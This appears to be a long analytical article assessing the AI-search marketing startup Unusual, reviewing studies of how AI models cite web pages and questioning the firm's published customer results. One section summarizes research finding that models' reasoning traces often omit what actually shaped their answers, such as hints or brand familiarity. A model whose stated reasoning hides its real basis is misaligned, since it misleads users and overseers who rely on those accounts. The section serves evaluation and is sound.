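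Random answers would pull a score based on two options towards 50. Suppose a model picks at random in half of its answers, and in the other half has a basis for judgment and picks "enterprises" 10 percent of the time. Its score would be 30. A score near 50, such as Reducto's later 54, could mean that the models' judgments are divided or that the models are picking at random.

This is a practical problem because models often decline to answer. In Seer Interactive's study, they declined to answer 31 percent of the prompts about the agency. Forcing them to choose would probably have turned some of those non-answers into preferences that no buyer would have seen.

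A survey question's wording may also affect which pages the model reads. ChatGPT builds its search queries from the user's question, so a question that contains "enterprises" is more likely to find a page about enterprise customers. If Unusual has just published such a page, ChatGPT may find it more often when answering the survey than when answering ordinary buyers. *GYROval* raises a related concern about questionnaires in general, which is that models can answer consistently when an item names the quality being measured but less consistently when they get everyday queries.

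*Survey Response Generation* (2025) uses a better method, in which a model answers freely and a second prompt is used to check whether the answer expresses a preference for exactly one of the survey's options. For a brand, one could ask "Who is this product for?" and count how many answers mention large companies. Unusual's public sample questions don't take this form, though the company may use others it hasn't published.

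Wording seems to have less effect on which brands get named. The 600 volunteers in SparkToro's study wrote prompts for the same need that barely resembled one another. The answers still named the same core brands, according to *Study* (2026), a summary by the website ASCII.

### Does a reasoning trace give the real reason?

Jack told SiliconANGLE that models "reveal their reasoning and the research that they do every time they respond." The claim about research is partly true. ChatGPT often answers without searching, but when it does search, it cites some of the pages it used.

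Differences in search queries and cited websites explain only part of the variation in ChatGPT's answers. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues scored the similarity of answers from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the top of each list. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question averaged 0.73. When ChatGPT had also used the same search query and cited the same websites for both answers, the average rose to 0.82.

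Answers can also stay similar when the sources change. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieved substantially different sources but produced similarly worded answers. Either the sources made much the same points, or the model was relying on something else. Either way, replacing one page would probably have made little difference to the answers.

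Jack's claim about reasoning is more doubtful. Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it reflects what the model relied on. They often test this by adding a misleading hint to a question. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure in which the hint's influence bypasses the trace. The model changes its answer to match the hint, but the trace stays almost the same and never mentions it.

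Something similar could easily happen with brands. A model might favour a famous supplier because the name was common in its training data, then give price and customer support as the reasons in its reasoning trace. A firm that took the trace literally would rewrite its client's pricing page without changing the model's preference.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined the internals of nine models on seven sets of reasoning problems. The models had often settled on an answer well before it appeared in the trace, and kept producing text that looked like reasoning. The largest had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), so they were probably much smaller than the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Outsiders can't repeat the test on those models because it requires access to their parameters.

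Traces are still worth reading. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research from 2025 showing that they tend to be faithful when a model needs the reasoning to reach its answer. The literature review in *Lie to Me* (2026) also reports that faithfulness depends on the model and the task. A model may depend on its trace more when it has to compare five unfamiliar suppliers from pages it has just retrieved than when it names a household brand from memory. If so, traces would be most useful to Unusual's smaller customers.

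Asking a model to explain itself afterwards doesn't reliably reveal what shaped its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that reasoning traces influence models' answers, but models fail to acknowledge that influence.

Unusual could check a model's stated reason with a method described in *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more consistent. It would change the factor given as decisive in the trace and see whether the answer changes accordingly. If the trace gives a missing security certificate as the reason for rejecting a supplier, Unusual could add the certificate to the text the model reads, change nothing else and ask again. If the model still rejects the supplier, it had some other reason. Unusual could do this without access to the model's weights and before writing any pages for the customer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for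 researchers, advises anyone who uses traces as evidence to check them and report the result. Unusual has not published such a check.

### A single question or a whole conversation

Despite these weaknesses, a broad survey may suit chatbots better than the ranking reports that many of Unusual's rivals sell. Maloney argued on *On Top of PR* that Google gave everyone who typed the same query the same ordered list. People who ask ChatGPT which hiking shoes to buy may each get a different answer, depending on their budget, where they hike and what they have told it before. Maloney added that the average ChatGPT conversation is eight messages long, so the first answer is usually followed by others.

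The contrast with Google is overstated. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues cite more than a decade of research showing that conventional search results also vary with time, place and user, though they seem to vary less than AI results. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after two months, the average overlap in pages was 18 percent for AI Overviews and 45 percent for ordinary Google results.

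AI services may also use more personal information. Daniel Wang, in a post promoting an article on a vendor's blog, writes that ChatGPT's memory feature can rewrite a restaurant search differently for a vegan in San Francisco and a meat-eater in Dallas. Wang adds that Google's AI Mode has been able to draw on a user's Gmail, photos and search history since January 2026. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tested without logging in and asked one question at a time, so their results don't cover personalization or longer conversations.

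Clovion AI, a research firm in Oslo, tested how a follow-up question changes which brands AI models recommend. It ran 69,120 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 36 categories of business and financial software, according to Search Engine Journal's *62% Of AI Brand Recommendations Vanish After One Buyer Question*. Each conversation began with a request such as "best CRM tools?" (software for managing customer relationships) and continued with one follow-up. 90 percent of the recommended brands remained when Clovion repeated the request, but 28 percent remained when it added "for a small team". Adding "for a large enterprise" had almost the same effect.

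After the extra detail, 72 percent of the brands disappeared, but about 10 percent of all the brands would have disappeared anyway. The 62 percent in the headline seems to be the difference between those two figures.

Clovion's 90 percent looks high compared with the results of the other repeatability studies, probably because Clovion repeated the question in the same conversation, so the model's input included its first list. The comparison between the two kinds of follow-up is still fair, because the input included that list in both.

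Buyers often want the list to change, since a team of five and a bank need different software. That supports Unusual's focus on whether models describe a product as right for a particular kind of customer. A company could appear in most general answers but drop out when a buyer mentions having 10,000 employees. SiliconANGLE reports that Unusual examines how models portray a company over several turns, although Unusual's published sample questions are single-turn.

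Clovion sells AI visibility monitoring, so it benefits from results that make a single check look inadequate. Its report also contained errors. Greg Jarboe, who wrote the Search Engine Journal column, asked whether 33 contradictions between the assistants were enough to support the report's conclusions. Clovion's chief operating officer, Zahir Hasan, replied that a designer had dropped a zero and the true number was 330. The same mistake had turned 2,040 brands into 204.

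The corrected figures also raise questions. Hasan's breakdown by assistant adds up to 350, perhaps because two assistants were sometimes wrong about the same fact. Every count in the breakdown ends in zero, so Clovion probably rounded them.

Clovion found that models tend to recommend the brands they describe as a good fit, but Hasan acknowledged that a company's real position in the market could explain both the description and the recommendation. Clovion has not run the test that Hasan said would settle the question, which is to change only a brand's public content and compare the models' answers with those for brands that changed nothing.

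## Does publishing new content change what AI models say?

Unusual writes what it calls "a reference manual for your company" to fill the gaps in what models can find about a customer. Y Combinator's profile of Unusual gives Unusual's own manual as an example. It is on a subdomain (a separate part of a website) whose address begins with "llms", for large language models.

Unusual says in its launch text that, within a month, two of the pages it wrote for Parley were among the three most important citations on their topic. The text doesn't explain how Unusual ranks citations by importance, or what happened in the same month on topics it didn't work on.

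The crawler visits that Unusual records are also weak evidence, because they show only that a crawler has fetched the page. A search still has to return the page, and the model still has to use it. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) repeatedly asked a small GPT-5.4 model with web search the same 651 questions about American home internet. The model consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited 3.

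Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change a page and compare the answers before and after.

### Where the "40 percent" comes from

Sellers of GEO often promise up to 40 percent more visibility. The figure comes from *GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2023), the paper that named the field.

For each query, Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the text of the top five Google results and had it write an answer citing them. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and asked GPT-3.5 to answer again. GPT-3.5 wrote five answers each time to reduce the effect of chance.

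They scored each page by its share of the answer:

share = (weighted words in sentences that cite the page) ÷ (weighted words credited to all five pages)

A sentence's weight falls exponentially with its position, on the theory that readers pay more attention to the beginning. The five pages' shares add up to 100, so the average is 20.

Before any rewriting, the chosen pages had an average share of 19.3. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2, a 41 percent increase. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2, and adding references raised it to 24.6. Stuffing the page with words from the query, an old SEO trick, lowered it to 17.7.

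The 41 percent is therefore the best of nine results, and it measures how much of an answer a page takes up. It can't be used to predict visits to a website, because nobody in the experiment clicked on anything. Nor can it be used to predict the chance of being found, because the researchers had already given the page to the model. That fixed the first two of the three probabilities that make up the chance of a citation at 100 percent. If ChatGPT's search returns a page 3 percent of the time, a rewrite that only makes the page more quotable won't change that rate.

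Aggarwal and colleagues also tested their methods on Perplexity, where adding quotations raised the share from 24.1 to 29.1. But Martinez points out that the team uploaded the texts as files, so Perplexity didn't have to find them on the web.

Some of the rewrites also added claims whose source is doubtful. In one published example, a passage about robots and jobs gained "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement", with no source for the number, and its visibility rose by 65.5 percent. A company that did this to its own website would mislead people and take a legal risk.

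### Rewriting a page the model already has

Later researchers kept the basic design, with the pages already in front of the model, and mostly found much less.

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested seven of the earlier methods and two new ones on about 1,900 queries in six domains: retail products, video games, books, general web questions, news and debates. It measured how early in its answer the model cited the rewritten text. With GPT-4o mini, 3 of 54 combinations of method and domain showed a statistically significant improvement. (The published results list ten methods, which would make 60 combinations.) With Claude 3.5 Haiku, none did, and most of the rewrites moved retail products down by about half a place.

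Two of the three successes are relevant to Unusual and came from a method inspired by llms.txt, a proposed standard for a file that summarizes a website for language models. Puerto and colleagues had a model write a short summary of each product description and placed it above the original text. This moved retail products up by an average of 0.36 places and video games by 0.24. Of the retail products, 61 percent stayed where they were, 26 percent rose and 13 percent fell.

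So text written for AI systems can help a little, at least with one older model. But the summary was on a page the model was already reading, whereas a manual on its own subdomain has to get into the search results by itself.

Moving a retail description to the top of the model's input raised it by 2.77 places, nearly eight times as much as the summary did. Companies can't choose that position directly because it depends on the search.

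Puerto and colleagues attribute their weaker results to the choice of measure. The earlier study's rise from 19.3 to 27.2 already includes the weighting for position, so they are wrong that its scores generally fell once it took position into account. A better explanation may be that the two measures capture different things, since a page full of quotations can fill more of an answer without the model citing it any earlier. The models and the types of text also differed.

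Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, isolated the features of a page more carefully. They started from 100 reviews of consumer products, replaced the brand names with invented ones, and produced pairs of texts that differed in a single respect, such as whether they stated the price. They gave each pair to six models in both orders and recorded which text the model cited first. They tested 18 such factors, with many repetitions, for a total of 252,000 trials.

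Four factors mattered on all six models: whether the text was on topic, came first, gave a price and carried a 2026 date instead of a 2019 one. Specifications, evidence for claims and depth of coverage helped on most models. Formatting made little difference.

The four main effects vary more than Vishwakarma and colleagues suggest. They describe all four as very large, with odds ratios above 100 on every model, but GPT-5 Mini's ratio for price was 6.26. At that ratio, the model would cite the text with a price first about 86 percent of the time in a typical case, which is still a big difference for one line of text. Many companies that sell to large enterprises ask buyers to get in touch for a quote, so the price effect is awkward for them. The advice about dates also needs a qualification, because a recent date didn't reliably beat having no date.

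The three researchers work for Sprinklr, a marketing software company. In their artificial setup, the model saw two texts, had to cite its sources, and never ran a real search. Their study also counted only the first citation, which exaggerates the importance of order. Chen and Koudas gave models eight real sources at a time and recorded every source the models cited. ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60 percent of answers when it came first and 43 percent when it came last. Order made no difference for Gemini's model.

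The most recent of these experiments compares the effect of a page's wording with the effect of the names on it. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) asked four current models to rank five product pages. They rewrote one page in three styles, with checks to keep every fact the same, and also swapped its brand and product names for invented ones. Across 38,400 rankings, the rewriting moved the page by an average of 0.02 places out of five, which could easily be chance. The page ranked 0.44 places higher with its real names than with the invented ones.

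Even a less popular real brand ranked 0.19 places higher than an invented one when both carried the same made-up product name. A startup that is absent from models' training data may therefore start slightly behind, whatever it publishes on its website. Monaco and colleagues used 24 questions from the Italian market, so the exact effect sizes may not apply to American business software.

These results are consistent with facts mattering more than phrasing. Polishing a page's wording has almost no effect, while leaving out something the buyer wants to know, such as the price, can lose the citation. However, adding statistics as decoration helped in none of the six domains in C-SEO Bench.

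That favours Unusual's method, which starts from missing information. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (Ramakrishna and Andreopoulos, 2026) tests the closest laboratory version, a program that maps the subjects a page covers, uses a database of related concepts to find missing ones, and adds a clause or sentence about each. Scores like those in the original GEO study rose by up to 15.9 percent, and pages gained citations almost twice as often as they lost them. But this test also fixed the five candidate pages in advance.

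### When the page has to be found first

In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) added the search step back by building a small search engine covering 171,003 web pages. For each query, a keyword search selected candidate pages, a model reordered them by relevance, and GPT-5 mini wrote an answer from the top ten.

They ran 2,700 queries and, for each, chose one page that had reached the final ten. They rewrote that page using ten published methods, without reference to the query, then put it back among the other pages and ran everything again. The table shows the average change relative to the original page.

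| What the researchers rewrote | In the search's top 20 | In the top 10 after reordering | Cited in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body text | −9% | −16% | −6% |
| Title, description, headings and data tags | +22% | −17% | +2% |
| Both | +15% | −25% | −5% |

Rewriting the body text, which is what most GEO research had studied, made citations less likely overall. One reason is that a rewrite could remove search keywords. For example, one meant to sound expert changed "sleeping" to "somnolence", so the page no longer matched a keyword search for "sleeping". Another is that a rewrite could push the answer into later paragraphs, which led the second model to rank the page lower even though the answer hadn't changed.

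A rewrite can therefore make a model more likely to cite a page it finds while making the page harder to find. Suppose a search returns a page 30 percent of the time and the model cites it in half of those cases. Each time a search runs, the page has a 0.30 × 0.50, or 15 percent, chance of being cited. If a more quotable version is cited in 55 percent of the cases where it is returned, but its less familiar words mean that searches return it only 25 percent of the time, the overall chance falls to just under 14 percent. An experiment that gives the page directly to the model would show only the improvement because it skips the search.

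The design makes the losses look somewhat worse than they are. The researchers chose only pages that were already in the final ten, so a page could stay or drop out, but none could rise from just below the cut. A single method, AutoGEO, also accounts for a good part of the average loss. Without it, rewriting body text would reduce citations by about 4 percent.

The type of search also matters. When Kim and colleagues replaced the keyword search with one that matches meaning, the loss at the search stage shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent. ChatGPT's search seems closer to one that matches meaning. Chen and Koudas found that the order of its results followed similarity of meaning more closely than shared keywords, though neither factor explained much of the order.

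Kim and colleagues also tried a rewrite designed for all the stages. It put important names and numbers in the title and description, moved the main claim to the top of the page, and kept each paragraph on topic. Citations rose from 50 to 58 percent, so careful rewriting can work even when a search comes first. However, shopping was the only subject in which all ten published methods reduced citations, perhaps because product pages are already well organized.

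Chen and Koudas provide the best evidence from real services. They collected daily answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity for 90 days in two markets, home internet and niche software for architecture and construction firms. The answers contained 468,037 citations. They compared pages on the same site to separate the effect of a page from the reputation of its website.

Comparing pages within the same site gave very different results for the usual GEO advice. Across all websites, pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18.1 percent more citations than pages without one. Compared with other pages on the same site, they had 3.4 percent fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. The overall gap appeared because popular websites use these blocks more often. The same was true of summary boxes, author details and the hidden tags that describe a page to search engines.

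Only a close match between the page and the questions people ask held up. Pages whose titles matched one standard deviation better had 14.1 percent more citations, and those with a better-matching paragraph had 15.5 percent more. This supports Unusual's practice of publishing a page on a specific question, such as how a legal AI tool separates one law firm's data from another's.

But a page's features explained only 2.8 percent of the differences in ChatGPT's citations between pages on the same site. How often ChatGPT's search returned a page, and how high it ranked the page, explained 32 percent. Some of that is inevitable, because ChatGPT cited only pages its search had returned. The factors that decide the search ranking are mostly unknown. A good position on Google isn't the explanation, since 97 percent of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's first 50 results for the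 same searches.

None of these studies tested Unusual's method, which is to publish new pages and wait. In the closest test, which Martinez describes, Watanabe and Nakayashiki changed some pages of a live website to suit AI systems and left others alone. Visits from ChatGPT to the whole site rose to 5.7 times their earlier level, but visits to the unchanged pages also rose, to 3.5 times their earlier level, because more people were using ChatGPT.

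After allowing for that growth, Watanabe and Nakayashiki estimated that the changes had multiplied visits by 1.82, with a plausible range of 1.31 to 2.54. When they tested the estimate by pretending the changes had happened at other times, effects that large turned up by chance about one time in six, so the result is promising but weaker than it first looks. A company that saw only the 5.7 figure would have credited its new content with much of ChatGPT's own growth.

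### A company's own pages or other people's

Some research supports Maloney's preference for earned media. *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared AI search services with Google and found that the AI services had an "overwhelming" bias towards earned media over brands' own websites and social media. Google's results were more evenly mixed.

*Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (Kumar, 2026) analyzed 149,912 citations from five AI services between March and May 2026. Kumar works for Ranqo, which sells AI visibility tracking, and the data cover 102 brands on its platform. Only 2.9 percent of the citations led to the website of the brand in question, while 75.2 percent led to the websites of other companies, including competitors. News sites supplied 3.8 percent and forums 3.3 percent, so the low share for brands' own websites does not clearly support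 the importance of earned media.

Chen and Koudas found that 64 percent of ChatGPT's citations about home internet went to internet providers' own websites, compared with 17 percent of Gemini's.

The 64 percent and the 2.9 percent conflict less than they seem to, because Chen and Koudas counted nine providers together. If the nine had equal shares, each would get about 7 percent of ChatGPT's citations. In both studies, company websites matter a lot, but any single company's website supplies a small part of the material a model uses about its market. The biggest difference is between services, so a customer whose buyers use Gemini has more reason to seek outside coverage than one whose buyers use ChatGPT.

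How valuable ranked lists, such as "best CRM tools", appear to be for brands depends on how citations are counted. They made up about 21 percent of all citations in Kumar's data, more than any other format, and Kumar calls them the most valuable pages for a brand to get onto. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT often retrieved list pages, but its odds of citing one were about half its odds of citing another kind of page at the same position in its search results. These findings can both be true if lists are so common that they fill the search results. A company that gets onto one more list can't assume that the model will cite that list.

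The counts also don't show that coverage causes recommendations. A good product tends to get favourable reviews, and a model may recommend it for unrelated reasons. Cause and effect can also run the other way. In the home internet market, 28 percent of ChatGPT's search queries contained a brand that the user hadn't mentioned. If the model already favours a brand and searches for it by name, it will find and cite articles about that brand, which then look like the reason for a recommendation that was likely anyway. In 46 percent of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand that wasn't in the question, no page it cited mentioned that brand.

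The case for outside coverage is stronger for little-known companies. Without a search, the model behind ChatGPT could name the construction software vendors Chen and Koudas tracked for only 2 to 16 percent of the questions. When ChatGPT cited an outside page that named a vendor, the odds that its answer named the vendor were about 40 times higher, compared with about 4 times higher for the big internet providers. Monaco and colleagues found something similar in Italy. For 36.2 percent of the brand mentions they could check, the brand appeared in the retrieved material only on other organizations' pages.

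These are still correlations. Settling the question would require arranging coverage for a random half of a group of similar companies and comparing AI models' answers about the two halves. Kumar proposed randomized trials of Ranqo's recommendations but had not run them.

If the pattern is causal, Unusual's smaller customers would depend most on outside coverage, which they have to get for themselves, while Unusual writes the pages customers own. Those pages would still be of some use, because vendors' websites received about half of each service's citations in the construction software market. The pages also give journalists and reviewers accurate information to work from.

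### How long does a correction last?

Seer Interactive, the marketing agency that found AI models repeating an old complaint about staff turnover, tried to correct it. Its chief executive, Wil Reynolds, describes what happened in *GEO Experiment* (2026).

The phrase "high account manager turnover" had appeared 67 times in three months of answers to questions about the agency, Seer. The answers repeatedly cited the same five review sites. The unhappy client's review was the only review of Seer on three of those sites. Reynolds believes models treat copies of one review as agreement among several people.

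Seer had never published a figure for staff turnover. It wrote a blog post giving its 79.2 percent retention rate and describing what it does to keep people. Perplexity cited the post the same day. After two citations, the complaint disappeared from the answers Seer was tracking.

The post's influence faded within months. Perplexity changed the sources it used, and by February it had almost stopped citing the post. The retention figure also disappeared from the answers. When Seer published an updated version, the citations and the figure both came back.

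Perplexity's quick response is good evidence that information from a new page can appear in an AI answer within hours. The Seer figure it repeated was nowhere else on the web, so the post was almost certainly the source. It is harder to explain why the complaint disappeared. ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews also stopped repeating it, although neither had cited the post. Seer had begun asking clients for new reviews too, and both those reviews and changes in the services themselves may have contributed.

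Reynolds writes that the complaint did not return when the citations faded. But in Seer's larger survey, from May and June 2026, most answers to one question mentioned it. Either the complaint came back later, or it had remained in answers to questions that Seer wasn't tracking during the experiment.

The post also may not have corrected anything. If 79.2 percent is an annual rate, about one employee in five leaves each year. The figure also covers all staff, while the review was about account managers. A reader who saw both the review and the figure could conclude that the client had a point. Seer added context, which is probably the most an honest company can do about an opinion.

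Perplexity's change of sources was normal. Chen and Koudas measured how much the differences in citations between pages on the same website persisted from one fortnight to another. For ChatGPT, fortnights two weeks apart shared 40 percent of the variation, while those ten weeks apart shared 14 percent. For Perplexity, the figures were 22 percent and zero, but they are less reliable because it cited so few pages in the home internet study.

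Reynolds compares updating the post to whack-a-mole. Seer now plans to put its retention rate and other facts on one permanent page that it can keep current, much like the reference manual that Unusual sells. It will also keep asking clients for reviews.

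## What do Unusual's customer results show?

Unusual has published results for three named customers, Reducto, Parley and Summit, and an average for all its customers. All the figures are Unusual's own. The rise in Reducto's perception score comes from the funding announcement in MarTech Series, and the Parley result comes from the launch text on Y Combinator's website. The other two come from a directory of companies' case studies, where the Reducto entry, *Reducto boosts AI perception and enterprise visibility with Unusual*, is two paragraphs long and the Summit entry, *How Summit 2x-ed their AI Referrals in 2 Months*, has little beyond its title.

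| Customer | Published result | Period | What Unusual left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducto | Enterprise-readiness score rose from 18 to 54 out of 100 | Three months | How it calculates the score |
| Reducto | "Citation share" rose elevenfold | Not stated | The starting share and the questions |
| Parley | Two pages among Perplexity's three most important citations on one topic | Within a month | How it ranks citations |
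| Summit | Visits from links in AI answers doubled | Two months | The number of visits |

The Reducto case study also mentions a threefold improvement in the readiness score, which is the same increase from 18 to 54.

### What the results measure

Unusual doesn't define "citation share". It probably means the proportion of citations, or of answers, that link to Reducto's pages. An elevenfold increase could take Reducto from 5 percent to 55 percent, or from 0.1 percent to 1.1 percent, a change few buyers would notice. The figure also covers only "relevant prompts". If Unusual chose prompts that matched the subjects of its new pages, a large increase was likely.

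The Parley result has the clearest cause, because Perplexity could not have cited the two pages before Unusual published them. But the topic, SOC 2-compliant AI products for law firms, was narrow. SOC 2 is a standard for auditing how companies protect their customers' data. Unusual does not report how many people ask Perplexity about these products, or whether Perplexity recommended Parley more often afterwards.

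Summit's visits may have gone from 20 to 40 or from 20,000 to 40,000. According to a testimonial on FeaturedCustomers, another directory, AI agents began citing Summit once its reference pages were live, "and qualified conversations followed". A qualified prospect is one who seems likely to buy, so this is the closest any of the results comes to a sale, but the testimonial includes no figures. The directory also gives Unusual 4.8 out of 5 from 117 "reference ratings", but it lists only seven testimonials and two case studies, and it is unclear who gave the ratings.

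According to the Reducto case study, the company was losing deals with large customers because AI models described it as a niche tool. Unusual has not identified any deal that Reducto lost for this reason, or any that it won after the models' answers changed.

### Two versions of the 40 percent

Two sources describe Unusual's average result differently. *Unusual B2B Case Studies & Customer Successes* reports that customers are "growing their leads from AI 40% per month" on average. According to the company description on StartupOG, a startup directory, a typical customer gets over 40 percent more traffic from AI models within a month of going live.

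These are very different claims. A lead is a potential customer who has shown some interest, for example by asking for a demonstration, while traffic includes everyone who clicks a link. With growth of 40 percent a month, one of Unusual's customers would have 2.7 times as many leads after three months and 57 times as many after a year, so the claim can only describe a short period. In the StartupOG version, the 40 percent is a single rise, with no indication of what happens afterward.

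An "average" result can also differ from a "typical" one. If four customers grew by 10 percent and a fifth customer grew by 160 percent, the average would be 40 percent, four times the growth most of them saw. Unusual has not published the dates or the number of customers behind either figure.

Summit's doubling in two months is equivalent to growth of about 41 percent a month, almost exactly the claimed average for leads. Companies usually publicize their better results, so it is a little odd that one of only two customers in the directory did no better than average. Perhaps the average comes from very few customers.

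### Could Reducto's score have risen by chance?

Chance in the sampling of answers is the easiest explanation to check. Suppose the score is the percentage of 100 independent yes-or-no answers that call Reducto ready for large enterprises. This is only an illustration, because Unusual's scoring method is not public. The usual 95 percent margin of error for the difference between two such percentages is:

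1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 100 + 0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.12

The rise would then be 36 points, give or take about 12. Even the bottom of that range, 24 points, is a substantial change.

The margin of error would be wider if the answers came from repeating a few questions, but Unusual says it asks hundreds. The models' answers about Reducto probably did change, though the cause is harder to establish.

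### What else could have changed the answers

On 14 October 2025, Reducto announced a $75 million funding round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to *Reducto Secures $75 Million Series B* (2025), a notice from Cooley, the law firm that advised Reducto. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported that the round valued Reducto at $600 million, three times its valuation six months earlier. In its coverage of the round, The American Bazaar listed global financial firms and Fortune 10 companies among Reducto's clients and quoted an Andreessen Horowitz partner on the product experience that "enterprise customers love".

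That news is the kind of evidence a model would need to describe Reducto as ready for large enterprises, and it came from outside Unusual's project. The project was almost certainly under way when the news came out on 14 October. Unusual's product went on sale in September 2025, and the company announced the score on 5 January 2026, so any three-month project between those dates includes that day. Reducto may have been a trial customer before the launch, but the project would have missed the news only if it had begun before mid-July.

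The AI services were changing as well, and the models that gave Reducto 54 may not be the ones that gave it 18.

The number of citations in ChatGPT's responses changed sharply during the same months. Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* reports that the average rose from 5.7 to 10.4 per response, starting around 1 December 2025. Built In's *How to Make Brand Content More Visible in AI Search* reports a later drop for questions about particular brands, from 4.95 to 2.96 citations per answer between mid-January and early March 2026.

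Such a change could affect Reducto's citation share if the share counts answers that cite Reducto at least once. If each citation had a 1 percent chance of leading to Reducto, the move from 5.7 to 10.4 citations would raise that share from about 5.6 to 9.9 percent. The share would nearly double without a change to anyone's website, though that is still far less than an elevenfold increase.

The questions may also have changed between the two surveys, and Unusual has not published either set. If Unusual added questions about security or large clients while writing pages on those subjects, the second survey would have been easier for Reducto than the first.

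### Why Reducto?

Unusual claimed dozens of customers but gave a score for only one in its announcement. If a company chooses which customer to report after seeing the results, its service can look effective even if it does nothing. Suppose Unusual had 30 customers, and their scores drifted at random over three months with a standard deviation of 15 points, so that about two-thirds ended within 15 points of where they began. The largest rise would average about 31 points. The 15-point figure is an assumption, because Unusual has not published how much a score moves when nobody is trying to change it.

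Companies also tend to seek help when a score is low. If a score is low partly by chance, the next one will usually be higher even without help.

BoxGroup and Y Combinator had also invested in Reducto before they backed Unusual's round, so both investors gain if either company looks successful. This gives Reducto's founders more reason than most customers have to lend their name to an announcement, though it doesn't make the figures false.

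Reducto was also a promising case because it already served some of the largest American companies. Unusual writes in its job ad on Y Combinator for an AI strategist that marketing claims without substance "don't work anymore". A company whose product really is suited only to startups shouldn't expect the same rise.

Unusual may already have the data to rule out some of these explanations. In its advertisement for a founding engineer, also on Y Combinator, it says it can measure a brand "relative to their peers along any dimension". If the scores of Reducto's competitors rose by 20 points over the same three months, only 16 of Reducto's 36 points would need a separate explanation. If the competitors' scores stayed level, a general change in the models would be an unlikely cause, but Reducto's own news would still be a possible one. In the same advertisement, Unusual describes "remarkably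 stable beliefs" beneath the noise in models' answers. Reducto's monthly scores from before the project would show how stable the models' beliefs about it were.

### Growth that happens anyway

Summit's doubled visits and the 40 percent averages need a comparison even more than Reducto's score does, because chatbot use has grown fast. In Watanabe and Nakayashiki's test on a live website, which Martinez describes, visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7 times, but visits to unchanged pages also grew 3.5 times.

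Summit's figure needs the same kind of correction. If visits from AI services to similar companies grew by half over the same two months, Unusual's work would account for a factor of 2 ÷ 1.5, or 1.33, and if those visits doubled, it would account for none of the increase.

A doubling across all companies is quite possible. On 7 May 2026, ChatGPT began showing more prominent links to brands in its answers, and Similarweb's *ChatGPT Referral Traffic Near Triples Overnight* describes the effect on visits. A company that had signed up with Unusual in April could easily have credited its new pages with that jump. Summit's case study is undated, so outsiders can't tell whether the two months it covers included 7 May.

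Citations can mislead in the same way. *GEO Experiments*, a collection of tests by the AI search monitoring firm Otterly, reports that citations rose by 61 percent after the firm added "2026" to 11 page titles, but they also rose for a page it had not changed.

### A test that would settle it

Unusual could run a fair test with 20 new customers by writing the survey questions for each in advance and randomly choosing 10 to start now and 10 to start three months later. New models and growth in the use of ChatGPT would then affect both groups about equally. Funding news would vary by company, but would be no more likely to favour one group than the other.

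Assuming the same drift of 15 points, the difference between the two groups' average changes would have a margin of error of about 14 points. An effect as large as Reducto's 36 points would be easy to detect, but detecting a 10-point effect would require more companies.

Unusual could run a randomized test with a single customer by writing, say, 40 pages, publishing a random 20 and holding back the rest. SearchPilot already sells tests of this kind for conventional search, comparing changed and unchanged pages on the same website. Such tests would work well for measuring citations and visits, but less well for measuring how a model describes the brand, because one page can affect answers on another page's topic. For example, a new page on encryption could improve a model's answer about compliance even if the compliance page were held back.

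Martinez recommends asking each question in three to five wordings, repeated both close together and on several dates. Answers that involve no search or contain no citations should stay in the count. The researchers should decide beforehand what they will measure and how large a difference would matter. In a test of Unusual, some of the questions should come from real buyers and avoid words such as "enterprise", so that the test doesn't steer the search towards the new pages.

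Martinez also suggests a placebo, a text of similar length without the supposed improvement. This would be especially useful for Unusual because it could separate the effect of its diagnosis from the effect of publishing more pages. If ordinary pages about a customer raised the score as much as pages written to fill a "knowledge gap", the customer could skip the survey and save money.

Increased sales would justify the price, but the link from AI answers to sales is the least certain part of the evidence. Martinez rates confidence that citation scores predict clicks, conversions or revenue as "very low". Besides the Watanabe and Nakayashiki test, the survey found one other notable comparison, from Pinterest. Pinterest reported 20 percent more traffic than a control group but gave too little detail about how it divided the groups.

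Counting visits from AI links would miss part of any effect. PPC Land's *Your analytics are lying* reports a Similarweb study in which 55.9 percent of the visits influenced by AI came through a search engine, after someone read an AI answer and looked up the brand. People were 2.5 times more likely to visit a brand within a week if ChatGPT had recommended it. Similarweb sells traffic data, and some of those people may already have been leaning towards the brand. Still, a fair test should compare all new business in the two groups, not just customers who clicked a chatbot link.

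That takes a lot of data. If a company won 10 deals in the quarter before Unusual's work and 20 in the quarter after, the margin of error from chance alone would be about 11 deals either way, slightly more than the 10-deal improvement. A single enterprise software company could rarely prove the benefit from its own sales, but Unusual could pool results from many customers.

Unusual has not published a test with a comparison group, and neither have Reducto, Parley or Summit. Unusual's confidential briefing for strategist applicants covers the "impact generated" for customers, but the job advertisement doesn't mention a control group.

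## Are AI models persuaded as people are, and what if every brand tries?

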